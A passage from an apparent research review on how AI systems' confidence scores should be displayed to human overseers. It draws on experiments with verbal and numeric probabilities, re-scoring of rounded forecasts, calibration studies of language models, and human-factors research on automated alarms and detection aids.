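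The format also changed what people focused on. In the 1994 experiment, the gambles with larger prizes had lower chances of winning. People who saw the chances as numbers tended to rank the gambles by chance, and people who saw them as words tended to rank by prize. Which ranking was more profitable depended on the set of gambles. For example, a 50% chance of $10 is worth more than a 90% chance of $4, so ranking by prize is better. If the chance of $10 is only 30%, the $4 gamble is worth more, so ranking by chance is better. The two groups earned the same average profit because the experiment used equal numbers of both kinds of set.

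An employer can't count on such a balance. Clerks who see "likely correct" instead of "87%" might give too much weight to the size of the claim and too little to the chance that the software is wrong. Size should affect the decision, which is why the thresholds for $50 and $1,000 claims differed, but a clerk who gives it too much weight will check large claims that are almost certainly right and pass small ones that are doubtful.

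People often choose one gamble over another but then bid more for the one they rejected. In an experiment with six analysts and 60 decision makers, *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal* (González-Vallejo and Wallsten, 1992) found that these reversals were much less common when probabilities were given in words than in numbers. According to Budescu and Wallsten's account, bids were similar in both formats, but people took fewer risks in their choices when they saw numbers.

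The betting experiments provide little evidence about overseers who have evidence of their own. Erev and Cohen disguised the basketball events so that the students had to rely entirely on the experts. This allowed a clean comparison of formats, but it excluded the case where a precise score is most useful to a rational overseer, which is when they must combine it with something they noticed themselves.

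### Percentages shown to national security officials

Intelligence agencies have often refused to use percentages because they fear that readers will take them too seriously. A 2007 US intelligence estimate stated that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The same worry applies to an AI system's score shown as 87.34%. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry on 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers, and on 3,017 online respondents.

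In the first of two experiments, participants read invented scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. The estimates in each scenario were written either in words, using seven standard phrases, or as percentages. The percentages were the midpoints of the phrases' official ranges, rounded to the nearest five. Participants rated their support for the action and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

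Percentages made people more cautious than phrases did. Online respondents' support for acting was 0.45 points lower on average. Among 208 officials who read all three scenarios, the overall drop was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. The other 199 officials each read one version of the hostage rescue. Their average support for acting was 5.33 with phrases and 4.52 with percentages, while their average support for waiting was 3.14 with phrases and 4.11 with percentages. Both differences are close to half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Percentages did not consistently increase support for acting in any scenario.

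This is good evidence that numbers don't make officials rush. But it doesn't show that the percentages led to better decisions, since the scenarios had no right answer and readers of the two versions may not have received the same information. The table compares the percentages in the hostage rescue scenario with how people typically read the phrases. The typical readings come from an older survey of studies, which Friedman and colleagues used to check their second experiment.

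| Event | Phrase shown | Percentage shown | Typical reading of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| Soldiers rescue them alive, if they are there | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| US soldiers are hurt or killed | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians are hurt or killed | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

People typically read the phrases as a 59% chance of a successful rescue and a 16% chance of harm to civilians, whereas the percentages given were 52% and 35%. A perfectly rational reader who read the phrases this way would have been more cautious with the percentages. The phrases came with a diagram that showed all seven in order, so some readers, though probably not all, may have worked out that "unlikely" meant about 35%. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the numbers led people to consider the risks more carefully or just put them off.

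The second experiment asked people to state probabilities. Officials and online respondents answered questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or the seven phrases. To compare the answers fairly, the researchers converted both to the same coarse scale before computing Brier scores. People who used percentages scored worse, by 14% among officials and 11% among online respondents. Scoring each phrase at the midpoint of its official range gave gaps of 11% and 10%. Two other scoring methods, which allowed for people using the phrases differently from the official list, reduced the gaps to 4–8%.

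Excess certainty explains the difference. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points from 50%, and their phrases were 19 points from it. If something has a 70% chance of being true, someone who says 95% can expect a Brier score of about 0.27, while someone who says 80% can expect 0.22 (a lower score is better). The seven phrases may have kept people from using the ends of the scale. Most of the effect came from the weakest judges. Without the worst-scoring quarter of each group, the gap shrank to 5% among officials and 3% online. Among respondents who scored better than the median, the format made no significant difference.

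An earlier experiment found the opposite pattern. In *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments* (1993), Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick had 21 people judge 600 factual statements in numbers and in words. Accuracy was virtually identical, but people were more overconfident when they used words. They chose their own vocabulary and could express strong confidence in as many ways as they liked, while the officials had only seven phrases. The advantage in the later experiment may therefore come from the short fixed scale, a possibility Friedman and colleagues list as an open question.

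The result matters for AI oversight mainly when software asks overseers how confident they are, for example to calibrate its own score for each level of their confidence. A seven-step scale may record that confidence at least as accurately as a box for a percentage. Training overseers is another option. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

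### Whole numbers, decimals and ranges

The experiments so far compared words with numbers that had few digits. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, varied the number of decimal places. They asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using a website that estimates a person's risk of kidney cancer. After answering questions about their health, each person received an invented lifetime risk close to 2%, with up to three decimal places. Half received a figure from a series that rose slightly as decimals were added (2.1%, 2.13%, 2.133%), and half from a series that fell (1.9%, 1.87%, 1.867%). They then compared this figure with a second one, and about ten minutes later they were unexpectedly asked to recall both.

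| Decimal places | Average believability, 1 to 6 | Rated highly believable | How large the risk felt, 0 to 1 | Recalled exactly | Recalled to within half of the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.35 | 52% | 0.21 | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 4.24 | 45% | 0.24 | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | 4.21 | 45% | 0.23 | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 4.19 | 42% | 0.26 | 43% | 94% |

Decimals made the estimate slightly less believable and the risk feel slightly larger. The largest gap in believability, between no decimals and three, was about an eighth of a standard deviation. Only memory for the exact figure changed much, and few people need to remember a third decimal. When participants compared two figures side by side, 80% found them equally believable and 62% found them equally precise. Those who saw a difference mostly thought the longer number was more precise and more scientific, which gives some support to the worry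 about false precision.

Witteman and colleagues recommend whole numbers, with one decimal where users need it to tell two risks apart. For confidence scores in the middle of the scale, this agrees with the cost-loss arithmetic, in which rounding to whole percentages cost the clerk a quarter of a cent. But the participants had no decisions to make, and rounding 2.1% to 2% hides very little. Near the top of the confidence scale, rounding 99.6% to 100% hides the chance of error completely.

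There is less evidence about ranges. Witteman and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a risk felt larger when the text gave a range than when it gave a single figure, with no overall difference in credibility. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, a review of trials, found that 87% of people could repeat their exact estimated risk immediately after hearing it. In the one trial that compared formats, recall was the same for a single figure, a range, or both. In another trial, however, 71% of those who remembered their estimate believed their real risk was higher.

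### Gist and evaluation

Two theories from psychology could explain when the format matters. The first is fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna helped to develop. According to the theory, people store both the exact number and its gist, such as "small but not zero", and base decisions mainly on the gist. If so, people should forget extra digits, and those digits should not affect what they do.

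Witteman and colleagues' results fit this well. Adding decimals halved exact recall but hardly changed approximate recall. Some patients could repeat their risk but believed something else, which also suggests that people keep the figure and their own judgment apart. The 1994 gambles fit less well. If people had reduced a number and a matching phrase to the same gist, they should have ranked the gambles the same way with both, but they gave the probabilities more weight when they saw numbers.

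For an overseer, the theory matters most at the top of the scale. Scores of 99% and 99.9% probably have the same gist, "almost certain", so an overseer might treat them alike even when shown the exact numbers, though the first has ten times the error rate. Showing errors as counts might make the difference clearer, but counts mislead people in other ways. Witteman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

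The other explanation, from the psychologist Ellen Peters and colleagues, is that a label supplies an evaluation that a number lacks. Someone may not know whether a hospital score of 62 is good, but they can understand a rating of "fair" or "poor". Words for probability can also convey an evaluation. Gu, Honda and colleagues note in *The rational side of decision "bias" based on verbal probabilities* that people tend to take more risks after reading positively worded phrases such as "likely" than after negatively worded ones such as "doubtful". Software could describe the same score of 60% as "probably correct" or as "not certain to be correct", and the second wording would probably lead people to check more claims.

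But the 1988 lotteries showed hardly any sign of an added evaluation. People bid almost the same amounts whether a wheel was described by their own phrase for its odds or their own number. This is probably because a lottery with a stated prize is easy to evaluate, since the bettor can see what a 70% chance of winning is worth. Someone who reads that their risk of kidney cancer is 2% has no similar way to judge what that number means for them.

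The same difference exists between new and experienced clerks. A new clerk who doesn't know how often the software errs, or what a wrong payment costs, would get more help from a label such as "check this one" than from "87%". An experienced clerk who already uses a threshold of 0.9 can compare the number with it, and a label that changes to "high" at 80% would conflict with that threshold.

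## Forecasts and model scores re-scored after rounding

The experiments with numbers and words measured how people respond to a probability, but they didn't measure how much information its digits carry. Researchers can test that without human participants, using a large set of recorded probabilities whose outcomes they know. They compute the Brier score, move each probability to the midpoint of its band, and compute the score again. With three equal bands, for example, every probability above 66.7% becomes 83.3%. If the event happened, the score for a forecast of 70% then improves from 0.09 to 0.03, and the score for a forecast of 99% worsens from 0.0001 to 0.03. Over thousands of forecasts, the overall score gets worse if the digits carry information, and stays level or improves if they are noise.

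### 888,328 forecasts of world events

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, ran this test on data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency. The data cover 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The volunteers entered their forecasts as percentages, on average 76 days before a question closed. The project put some of them in teams, gave some an hour of training, and named the best 2% "superforecasters" each year.

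The table shows how much the Brier score worsened when the researchers rounded the forecasts to four scales. The official phrases are the seven that the Director of National Intelligence recommends, which cover ranges of unequal width. The three-band scale corresponds to "low", "moderate" and "high confidence", and the two-band scale to phrases such as "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Each cell gives the mean across questions, with the median in brackets.

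| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven official phrases | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 (0.121) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 (0.162) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 (0.100) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
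| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The researchers got the 562% by calculating the percentage change in score for each question and then averaging those percentages. The superforecasters' overall score can't have risen by 562%, from 0.093 to 0.62, because two bands turn every forecast into 25% or 75%, which makes the worst possible score 0.56. The average is so high because even a small rise is an enormous percentage when a score starts close to zero. Suppose a forecaster gave 98% to one event and 80% to another, and both happened. Three bands turn both forecasts into 83.3%. The score for the 98% forecast rises from 0.0004 to 0.028, or about 6,800%, while the score for the 80% forecast improves by 31%. The average of the two percentage changes is about 3,400%, but the average score rises only 38%, from 0.020 to 0.028.

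The medians better reflect the usual loss. Worsening the superforecasters' median score of 0.032 by 54.7% raises it to about 0.05. For an overseer with $100 at stake on each decision, that increase costs about 88 cents per decision, averaged over all possible thresholds. The 1.7% worsening from using the seven official phrases would cost about 3 cents, close to what the clerk lost by rounding evenly spread scores to tens.

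The placement of the bands matters as much as their number. Seven equal bands round a forecast of 99% to 93%. The official list starts "almost certain" at 95%, so it rounds the same forecast to about 97%. Because its end bands are narrow, its "likely" and "unlikely" bands are wide, and these make a majority of forecasts worse. The superforecasters still lose far less accuracy on average with the official list than with equal bands, because most of their loss from equal bands comes from the ends of the scale. Equal bands worsened their forecasts in the top and bottom bands by 85.8% on average, and those in the middle band by 1.8%.

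Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal bands into which they could round forecasts without a detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters needed 11.3 on average, about as many values as rounding to tens allows. In the researchers' regressions, an otherwise average forecaster who was not a superforecaster needed fewer than four. An hour of training added about two thirds of a band, while education and numeracy made no measurable difference. When the researchers pooled everyone's forecasts and ran the calculation for each question, the average was 6.1 bands, and 42% of questions needed more than seven.

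Rounding does little harm to poor forecasters' scores because their extra digits contain little information, and it even improves some of their scores. When the researchers rounded everyone's forecasts to seven equal bands, scores at the top and bottom of the scale improved by 0.5% on the median question, because rounding made overly extreme forecasts more moderate. This probably explains most of the apparent conflict with the earlier experiment, in which overconfident national security officials scored better with seven phrases than with percentages. The tournament's best forecasters were barely overconfident, so coarser scales only removed information from their forecasts.

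### Weaknesses of rounding as a test

Rounding may lose information even when the loss is too small to detect. Someone who hesitates between 10% and 15% and settles on 12% has conveyed something, even if a few hundred outcomes are too few to show it. The number of bands that a forecaster seems to need grows with the number of questions answered, and Friedman and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from practice and how much from having more data to test. The averages of 11.3 and "fewer than four" are therefore better read as minimums.

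Rounding can also change scores erratically in small samples. If a 75% forecast is rounded to 77% and the event occurs, its score improves by chance, so scores can rise and fall as the rounding steps get wider. Equal steps are also too wide near 0% and 100%, where rounding can hide a small risk completely.

Moving forecasts to the midpoint of their band adds a loss that a better label would avoid. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a standard way to split the Brier score into uncertainty, reliability, and resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, reliability measures how closely each band's label matches the observed frequency, and resolution can improve with more bands. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that a given set of bands has a lowest possible score, which a forecaster reaches by labelling each band with the frequency observed in it.

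Suppose the insurance software gives 98% to nine claims in ten and 82% to the rest, and both figures are accurate. The Brier score is 0.0324. If the screen shows all these claims as "90%", the midpoint of a band from 80% to 100%, the score rises to 0.0388. If it shows them as "96.4%", their true average, the score is 0.0347. Nearly two thirds of the increase therefore came from using the midpoint as the label, and a developer with records of past outcomes could remove that part without adding more bands. Friedman and colleagues tried rounding to the average forecast in each band and got similar results, so the use of midpoints doesn't explain their main finding.

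An alternative test adds random noise to the forecasts. The tester converts each probability to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), adds a random amount, converts the result back and scores it, then repeats this hundreds of times and averages the scores. The tester then increases the noise until the average score is clearly worse, and uses that amount of noise as the measure of the forecaster's precision. The test uses log-odds because equal steps on that scale represent equal amounts of evidence. The mismatched signature that multiplied the clerk's odds of an error by 20, for example, adds 3.0 to the log-odds whatever the starting probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds turns 50% into 73%, 90% into 96%, and 99% into 99.6%.

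Adding noise to forecasts gives smoother results than rounding them, but a smooth decline in score can mislead. The test usually uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Symmetric noise on the log-odds scale worsens the expected logarithmic score of any forecast, even a made-up one such as 75% for every coin toss. Testers can usefully compare the decline with how quickly the scores of perfectly calibrated forecasts would worsen, but they must still decide how much decline counts as "clearly worse".

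Whichever test is used, averaging Brier scores hides much of a forecaster's performance near the ends of the scale. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions about events that happen 50% of the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who always gives the right frequency scores 0.149. Predicting the rare events perfectly improves this only to 0.125, while a moderate improvement on the 50% events improves it to about 0.1. An overseer whose threshold is 0.99 cares mostly about the rare events.

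### The values that AI systems return

Rounding AI systems' scores would make them substantially less accurate if they resemble a superforecaster's, but would make almost no difference if they resemble an untrained volunteer's. The best recent evidence concerns language models asked to state their confidence as a number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models roughly 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100.

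The table includes two measures of quality, the calibration gap and AUROC. The calibration gap is the average distance between stated confidence and observed accuracy. AUROC measures discrimination, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ten claims that scored 64% when right and 56% when wrong have an AUROC of 1, which falls to 0.5 when every score is rounded to 60%.

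| Model | Most common value | Share of answers with the three most common values | Distinct values used | Calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of answers) | 85% | 21 | 8 points | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 11 points | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 13 points | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 13 points | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 15 points | 0.79 |
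| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 17 points | 0.74 |

These models' scores separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they are badly calibrated and take few distinct values. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it gave a score of 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it gave 95. Between 89% and 97% of the models' scores were multiples of five, compared with 74% of the forecasts in the Good Judgment Project. When the researchers asked for a number from 3 to 38, most scores were still multiples of five, and up to 21% of a model's scores fell well outside the range.

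Dai and Wang found that models produced slightly better confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 20 than on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its skill at the task, with 1 as the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reached 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.90 on 0 to 10, 0.95 on 0 to 20 and 0.92 on 0 to 100. The scale from 0 to 20, which is equivalent to steps of five points on the scale from 0 to 100, gave the better result for all seven models. But the measure splits the scores at a single high cut, 0.9 or 0.95, and part of the difference may depend on which side of the cut the models' most common round numbers fall. Dai and Wang also changed the question they put to the model, whereas rounding scores that a model has already produced can't improve this separation in the same way.

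Models answering yes-or-no questions use even fewer values. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on three sets of questions, which made 25 usable combinations. Stated confidence usually ranked cases well, but it took only 1 to 13 distinct values in each combination, and recalibrating can't add more.

To get more values, Sun and colleagues asked the model ten narrower questions about each case and fitted a statistical formula to the answers. The method produced up to 282 distinct values in a test set of 300 cases, but the extra values were not always informative. For GPT-4.1-mini on one set of reading questions, the number of values rose from 6 to 184, while a measure of how well the score separated "yes" cases from "no" cases fell from 0.976 to 0.772. Guessing would have scored between 0.62 and 0.66. For Llama 3.1 8B,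 a much weaker model, the number of values on another set rose from 3 to 193 and the same measure improved from 0.799 to 0.905. A clerk who sees a score with many digits therefore can't tell from the number whether it is more or less useful than "95%".

Other studies have found the same clustering. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), a model that classifies images of bowel tissue gave only four confidence values, and more than 91% of its scores were ties. Sorting can leave tied images in file order, so the researchers broke the ties at random 200 times and averaged the results. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) used a four-level scale and found that, among models whose confidence was informative, those that rated nearly every answer as worth keeping had lower AUROCs,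 because having almost all the answers in one category left little to rank.

Token probabilities, which a developer reads from the model's internal calculations, have many more digits but cluster near 0 and 100%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examined three models judging whether answers to math problems were correct. Depending on the model and the set of problems, between 68% and 96% of the probabilities were within two points of 0 or 100%. One model produced only 144 distinct values across 1,319 judgments. Rounding to whole percentages would turn most of these probabilities into 0, 1, 99 or 100%, and this would matter mainly to overseers with high thresholds.

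Forecasts of real events are the nearest match to the Good Judgment data. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Brier scores from a 2024 benchmark of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 to 0.136 for the leading models. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) reported that forecasts built from GPT-4o's token probabilities scored 0.186 on a different set of questions, 19% better than GPT-4o without this method. Both results are old, and models have since improved. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that training a model with its forecast score as the reward reduced its Brier score and calibration gap on 965 new questions. If the pattern in human forecasts holds for models, rounding will reduce the accuracy of their forecasts more as the forecasts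 get better.

### How models use probability words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how much is lost when a designer asks a language model for a phrase instead of a number. They gave each of 19 models a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a matching phrase, then gave it the phrase in a separate query and asked for a number. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, 4.5 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points. Four of the smaller models had errors above 25 points, the error they would get by answering 50 every time.

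Rounding to the nearest ten moves a number by 2.5 points on average. Converting numbers to words and back moved them nearly twice as far, even with the best model. A small vocabulary was only part of the cause. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, which would give an average error of 1.7 points if they were well spaced. The rest of its error occurred because the number it gave for a phrase didn't match the numbers it had used that phrase to describe.

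Overseers also interpret probability phrases differently from models. The models put phrases in the same order as people do but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The average model assigned "possible" a probability of about 51%, compared with about 37% in earlier studies of people. Models also gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people do, so a clerk who reads that an error is "unlikely" would probably infer a smaller risk than the model assigns to the word.

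The phrases a model uses to express confidence may also have little to do with how often it is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's interpretations of 115 phrases and used them to convert models' hedges into scores. Scored this way, GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC of 0.41 on one set of school mathematics problems, which is worse than chance. When the researchers instead fitted a number to each phrase using the model's record of right and wrong answers, the AUROC rose to about 0.6, and on science questions it reached 0.70. The fitted numbers are weights for ranking answers, not accuracies, so the weight of 0 for "likely" on the science questions doesn't mean that every answer GPT-4o called likely was wrong.

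In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model's hedges matched its consistency, meaning how rarely its other answers to the same question contradicted the one given. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is no relation. Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised this only to between 0.55 and 0.59. The researchers then trained the models on answers with hedges chosen from a table of nine bands. This raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79, but lowered accuracy by up to 3.6 percentage points in the model they checked.

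The top band in that table labels everything above 90% "certain", which is too coarse for an overseer whose threshold is above 0.9. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### The missing test for AI scores

Nobody appears to have published a version of the Good Judgment test for current AI systems, rounding their recorded scores or forecasts to progressively wider bands and measuring the loss. The figures from Dai and Wang allow a rough calculation for the most common values. For a group of answers with the same score, the Brier score includes the square of the gap between that score and the group's accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy on answers scored 95 is 10 points below that score. Rounding 95 down to 90 cuts the gap to 5 points and improves the Brier score on those answers by 0.0075. Rounding it up to 100 widens the gap to 15 points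 and worsens the Brier score by 0.0125. Neither result shows whether the digits held information, since every answer in the group had the same digits.

Gemini 3.1 Pro would gain more from a cruder display. Three bands would turn its 100% scores into 83.3%, close to the 79% accuracy of those answers, and improve their Brier score by 0.042. Replacing 100% with 79% would improve it slightly more and keep the less common scores separate, so the gain from re-scoring doesn't show that three bands are better than whole percentages for this model. A fair test has to recalibrate the scores on one set of answers and then round them on another.

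On present evidence, the confidence that language models state in words or whole numbers looks more like the forecasts of untrained volunteers than those of superforecasters. Most of a given model's scores fall on three values, and those values are too high. Rounding the scores to the nearest multiple of five would lose almost no information, but coarser rounding could merge the few values that separate right answers from wrong ones. A classifier with hundreds of distinct, well-tested scores could lose more from rounding, closer to what the best forecasters lose.

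Re-scoring measures how much information a number gives a reader who uses all of it. The calculation assumes that someone who sees "high" acts on the exact midpoint of the band. An overseer who takes "high" to mean 99% loses more than the calculation shows, and one who checks every output anyway loses nothing. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a precise but inflated 95% leads people to accept answers they would have checked under a vaguer label.

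## Experiments with alarms and automated detection aids

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested how much of the information in a machine's signal people use. In their experiments, an automated aid looks for something, such as a faulty product or a hidden weapon, and a person decides how to respond to its signal. Some aids give only a yes-or-no signal, and others also show how strong the evidence is. Unlike the people in the betting experiments, these participants typically practiced with feedback on their mistakes, then made a hundred or more decisions with the same aid.

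### The best an operator and an aid can do together

Researchers predict the best possible result with signal detection theory. Suppose someone has to sort images of mixed blue and orange dots by which colour dominates. Each image leaves an impression somewhere between "clearly blue" and "clearly orange". The impressions from truly orange images form one bell curve, those from blue images form another, and the two overlap. The distance between the peaks in standard deviations, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the person can tell the colours apart. Researchers estimate it as

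d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, a hit is an orange image called orange, and a false alarm is a blue image called orange. A d′ of 0 means guessing. If the colours are equally common and the person draws the line halfway between the peaks, a d′ of 2 gives 84% correct answers and a d′ of 3 gives 93%.

An automated aid has its own d′. When its errors are independent of the person's, the log-odds from the two sources add up, and the highest d′ they can reach together is

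√(d′_operator² + d′_aid²)

If the operator has a sensitivity of 2 and the aid has a sensitivity of 3, their best combined sensitivity is 3.6, or 96.4% correct. The operator can reach this only by seeing the aid's full evidence. If the aid shows only "orange", the operator knows that the aid is right 93% of the time, which is odds of 14 to 1. The best strategy is then to overrule the aid only when the image favours blue by more than 14 to 1.

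A display can also fall between these two. For example, the aid could add "sure" when its own probability of being right is above 92%, and "unsure" otherwise. It would label about 77% of the images "sure" and be right on 98.6% of those and 76% of the rest.

| Strategy | Wrong answers per 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 159 |
| Always follow the aid | 67 |
| Best use of a yes-or-no signal | 51 |
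| Follow the aid when it is "sure", otherwise ignore it | 47 |
| Best use of "sure" and "unsure" | 39 |
| Best use of the aid's full evidence | 36 |

Giving operators the aid's full evidence prevents 15 more errors per 1,000 images than giving them a yes-or-no signal. Adding only a "sure" or "unsure" label to the signal prevents 12 of those 15. Operators can benefit from the label without doing any arithmetic, because following the aid only when it is sure works better than the best possible use of the yes-or-no signal.

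### Operators who did worse than their aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, gave people this dot task with an aid whose d′ was 3. They ran three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 adults. After 100 practice images, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. Participants learned after every image whether they had been right. The aid displayed a colour and a strength rating, such as "Orange 2.14", in the first and third experiments, and only the colour in the second. In the third experiment, participants also gained points for correct answers and lost points for errors.

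Participants were right on about 84% of the images on their own and about 90% with the aid, although they could have scored 93% by always copying its answer. Their d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without. The comparison between the first two experiments is imprecise, with a 95% interval running from an advantage of 0.27 for the ratings to one of 0.41 for the colour alone. In theory, the ratings should have added about 0.3 to d′. People therefore probably did not get the whole theoretical benefit, but they may have got a small one.

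Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions. Across all three experiments combined, participants' d′ was 1.00 below the ceiling for full evidence and 0.69 below the ceiling for a yes-or-no signal. The closest match was a model in which people copy the aid on a random 93% of the images, a share equal to the aid's reliability, and judge the rest themselves. But that model wrongly predicted how strongly people would lean towards the aid's colour.

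The leaning fits better with an account in which participants required less evidence for the answer the aid gave, but adjusted only about half as much as they should have. This is equivalent to treating a 93% reliable aid as if it were right about 78% of the time. A rival model, in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, fitted equally well, but only if those shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across people. Bartlett and McCarley thought it less plausible that people would differ so widely.

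They suggest that participants ignored the ratings to save effort. The feedback also gave participants little reason to use the ratings. Even an ideal user would have made only about 1.5 fewer errors per 100 images with them, a difference too small to notice among the errors everyone makes anyway.

The ratings were also hard to interpret. Participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely. A rating of 0.5 meant 82% and a rating of 2.14 meant 99.8%. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested whether a clearer format would help, in three more experiments with the same task and an equally reliable aid. In two of them, the aid gave its colour judgement with a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. A likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the evidence is under one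 colour than under the other, so "Orange 2.14" would become about 600 to 1. In the third, the aid expressed its confidence in words, or in words combined with a visual-spatial display.

Performance was similar in all the formats and again matched some of the least efficient models. Bartlett and McCarley concluded that changing the format is unlikely to dramatically improve how well people use such aids. This is the most direct comparison of numbers and words in the alarm literature for people who judge the evidence themselves. The choice between the two seems to have mattered far less than people's reluctance to rely on the aid in any format.

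*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found the same shortfall in a more realistic setting, a simulated baggage check. The shortfall grows as aids improve. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Only the two better aids improved people's discrimination, yet people came closest to the best performance possible with their aid when they used the 60% one. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, explains that the best way to use a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, which people are already inclined to do. Overseers of a very accurate AI system would be in the same position as people using the most reliable aids, who wasted the most of the potential benefit.

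### Alarms that compete with other work

Participants in the dot task had only one thing to do, whereas pilots and control-room staff have several, and an alarm takes their attention away from their other tasks. Designers usually set alarms to go off on weak evidence so that they miss almost nothing, which produces many false alarms. Operators then respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect.

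In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which uses several levels to show how probable it is that something is wrong. Their participants steered a tracking display while judging whether four numbers on a screen came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A four-level alarm accompanied the number task. The researchers reported that likelihood alarms could improve how people divided their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load. However, only four people took part, and the benefit over a yes-or-no alarm appeared only when the workload was high. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, also found the advantage mainly under high workload. Their participants responded to fewer alarms overall but were more likely to respond to the true ones.

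The clearest evidence about attention comes from Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). Sixty people ran a simulated chemical plant, calculating and ordering supplies while an alarm system checked a container of product every eight seconds. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for each container they repaired needlessly or wrongly left unrepaired. Half of them had a plain red alarm. The other half saw the same alerts split into amber warnings, which were often wrong, and red alarms, which were right 14 times in 16. Half of each group could also click to inspect the container and find out for certain whether it needed repair.

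| Response | Plain alarm | Amber warning | Red alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when inspection was impossible | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Inspected first, when inspection was possible | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Repaired without inspecting, when inspection was possible | 1% | 1% | 63% |

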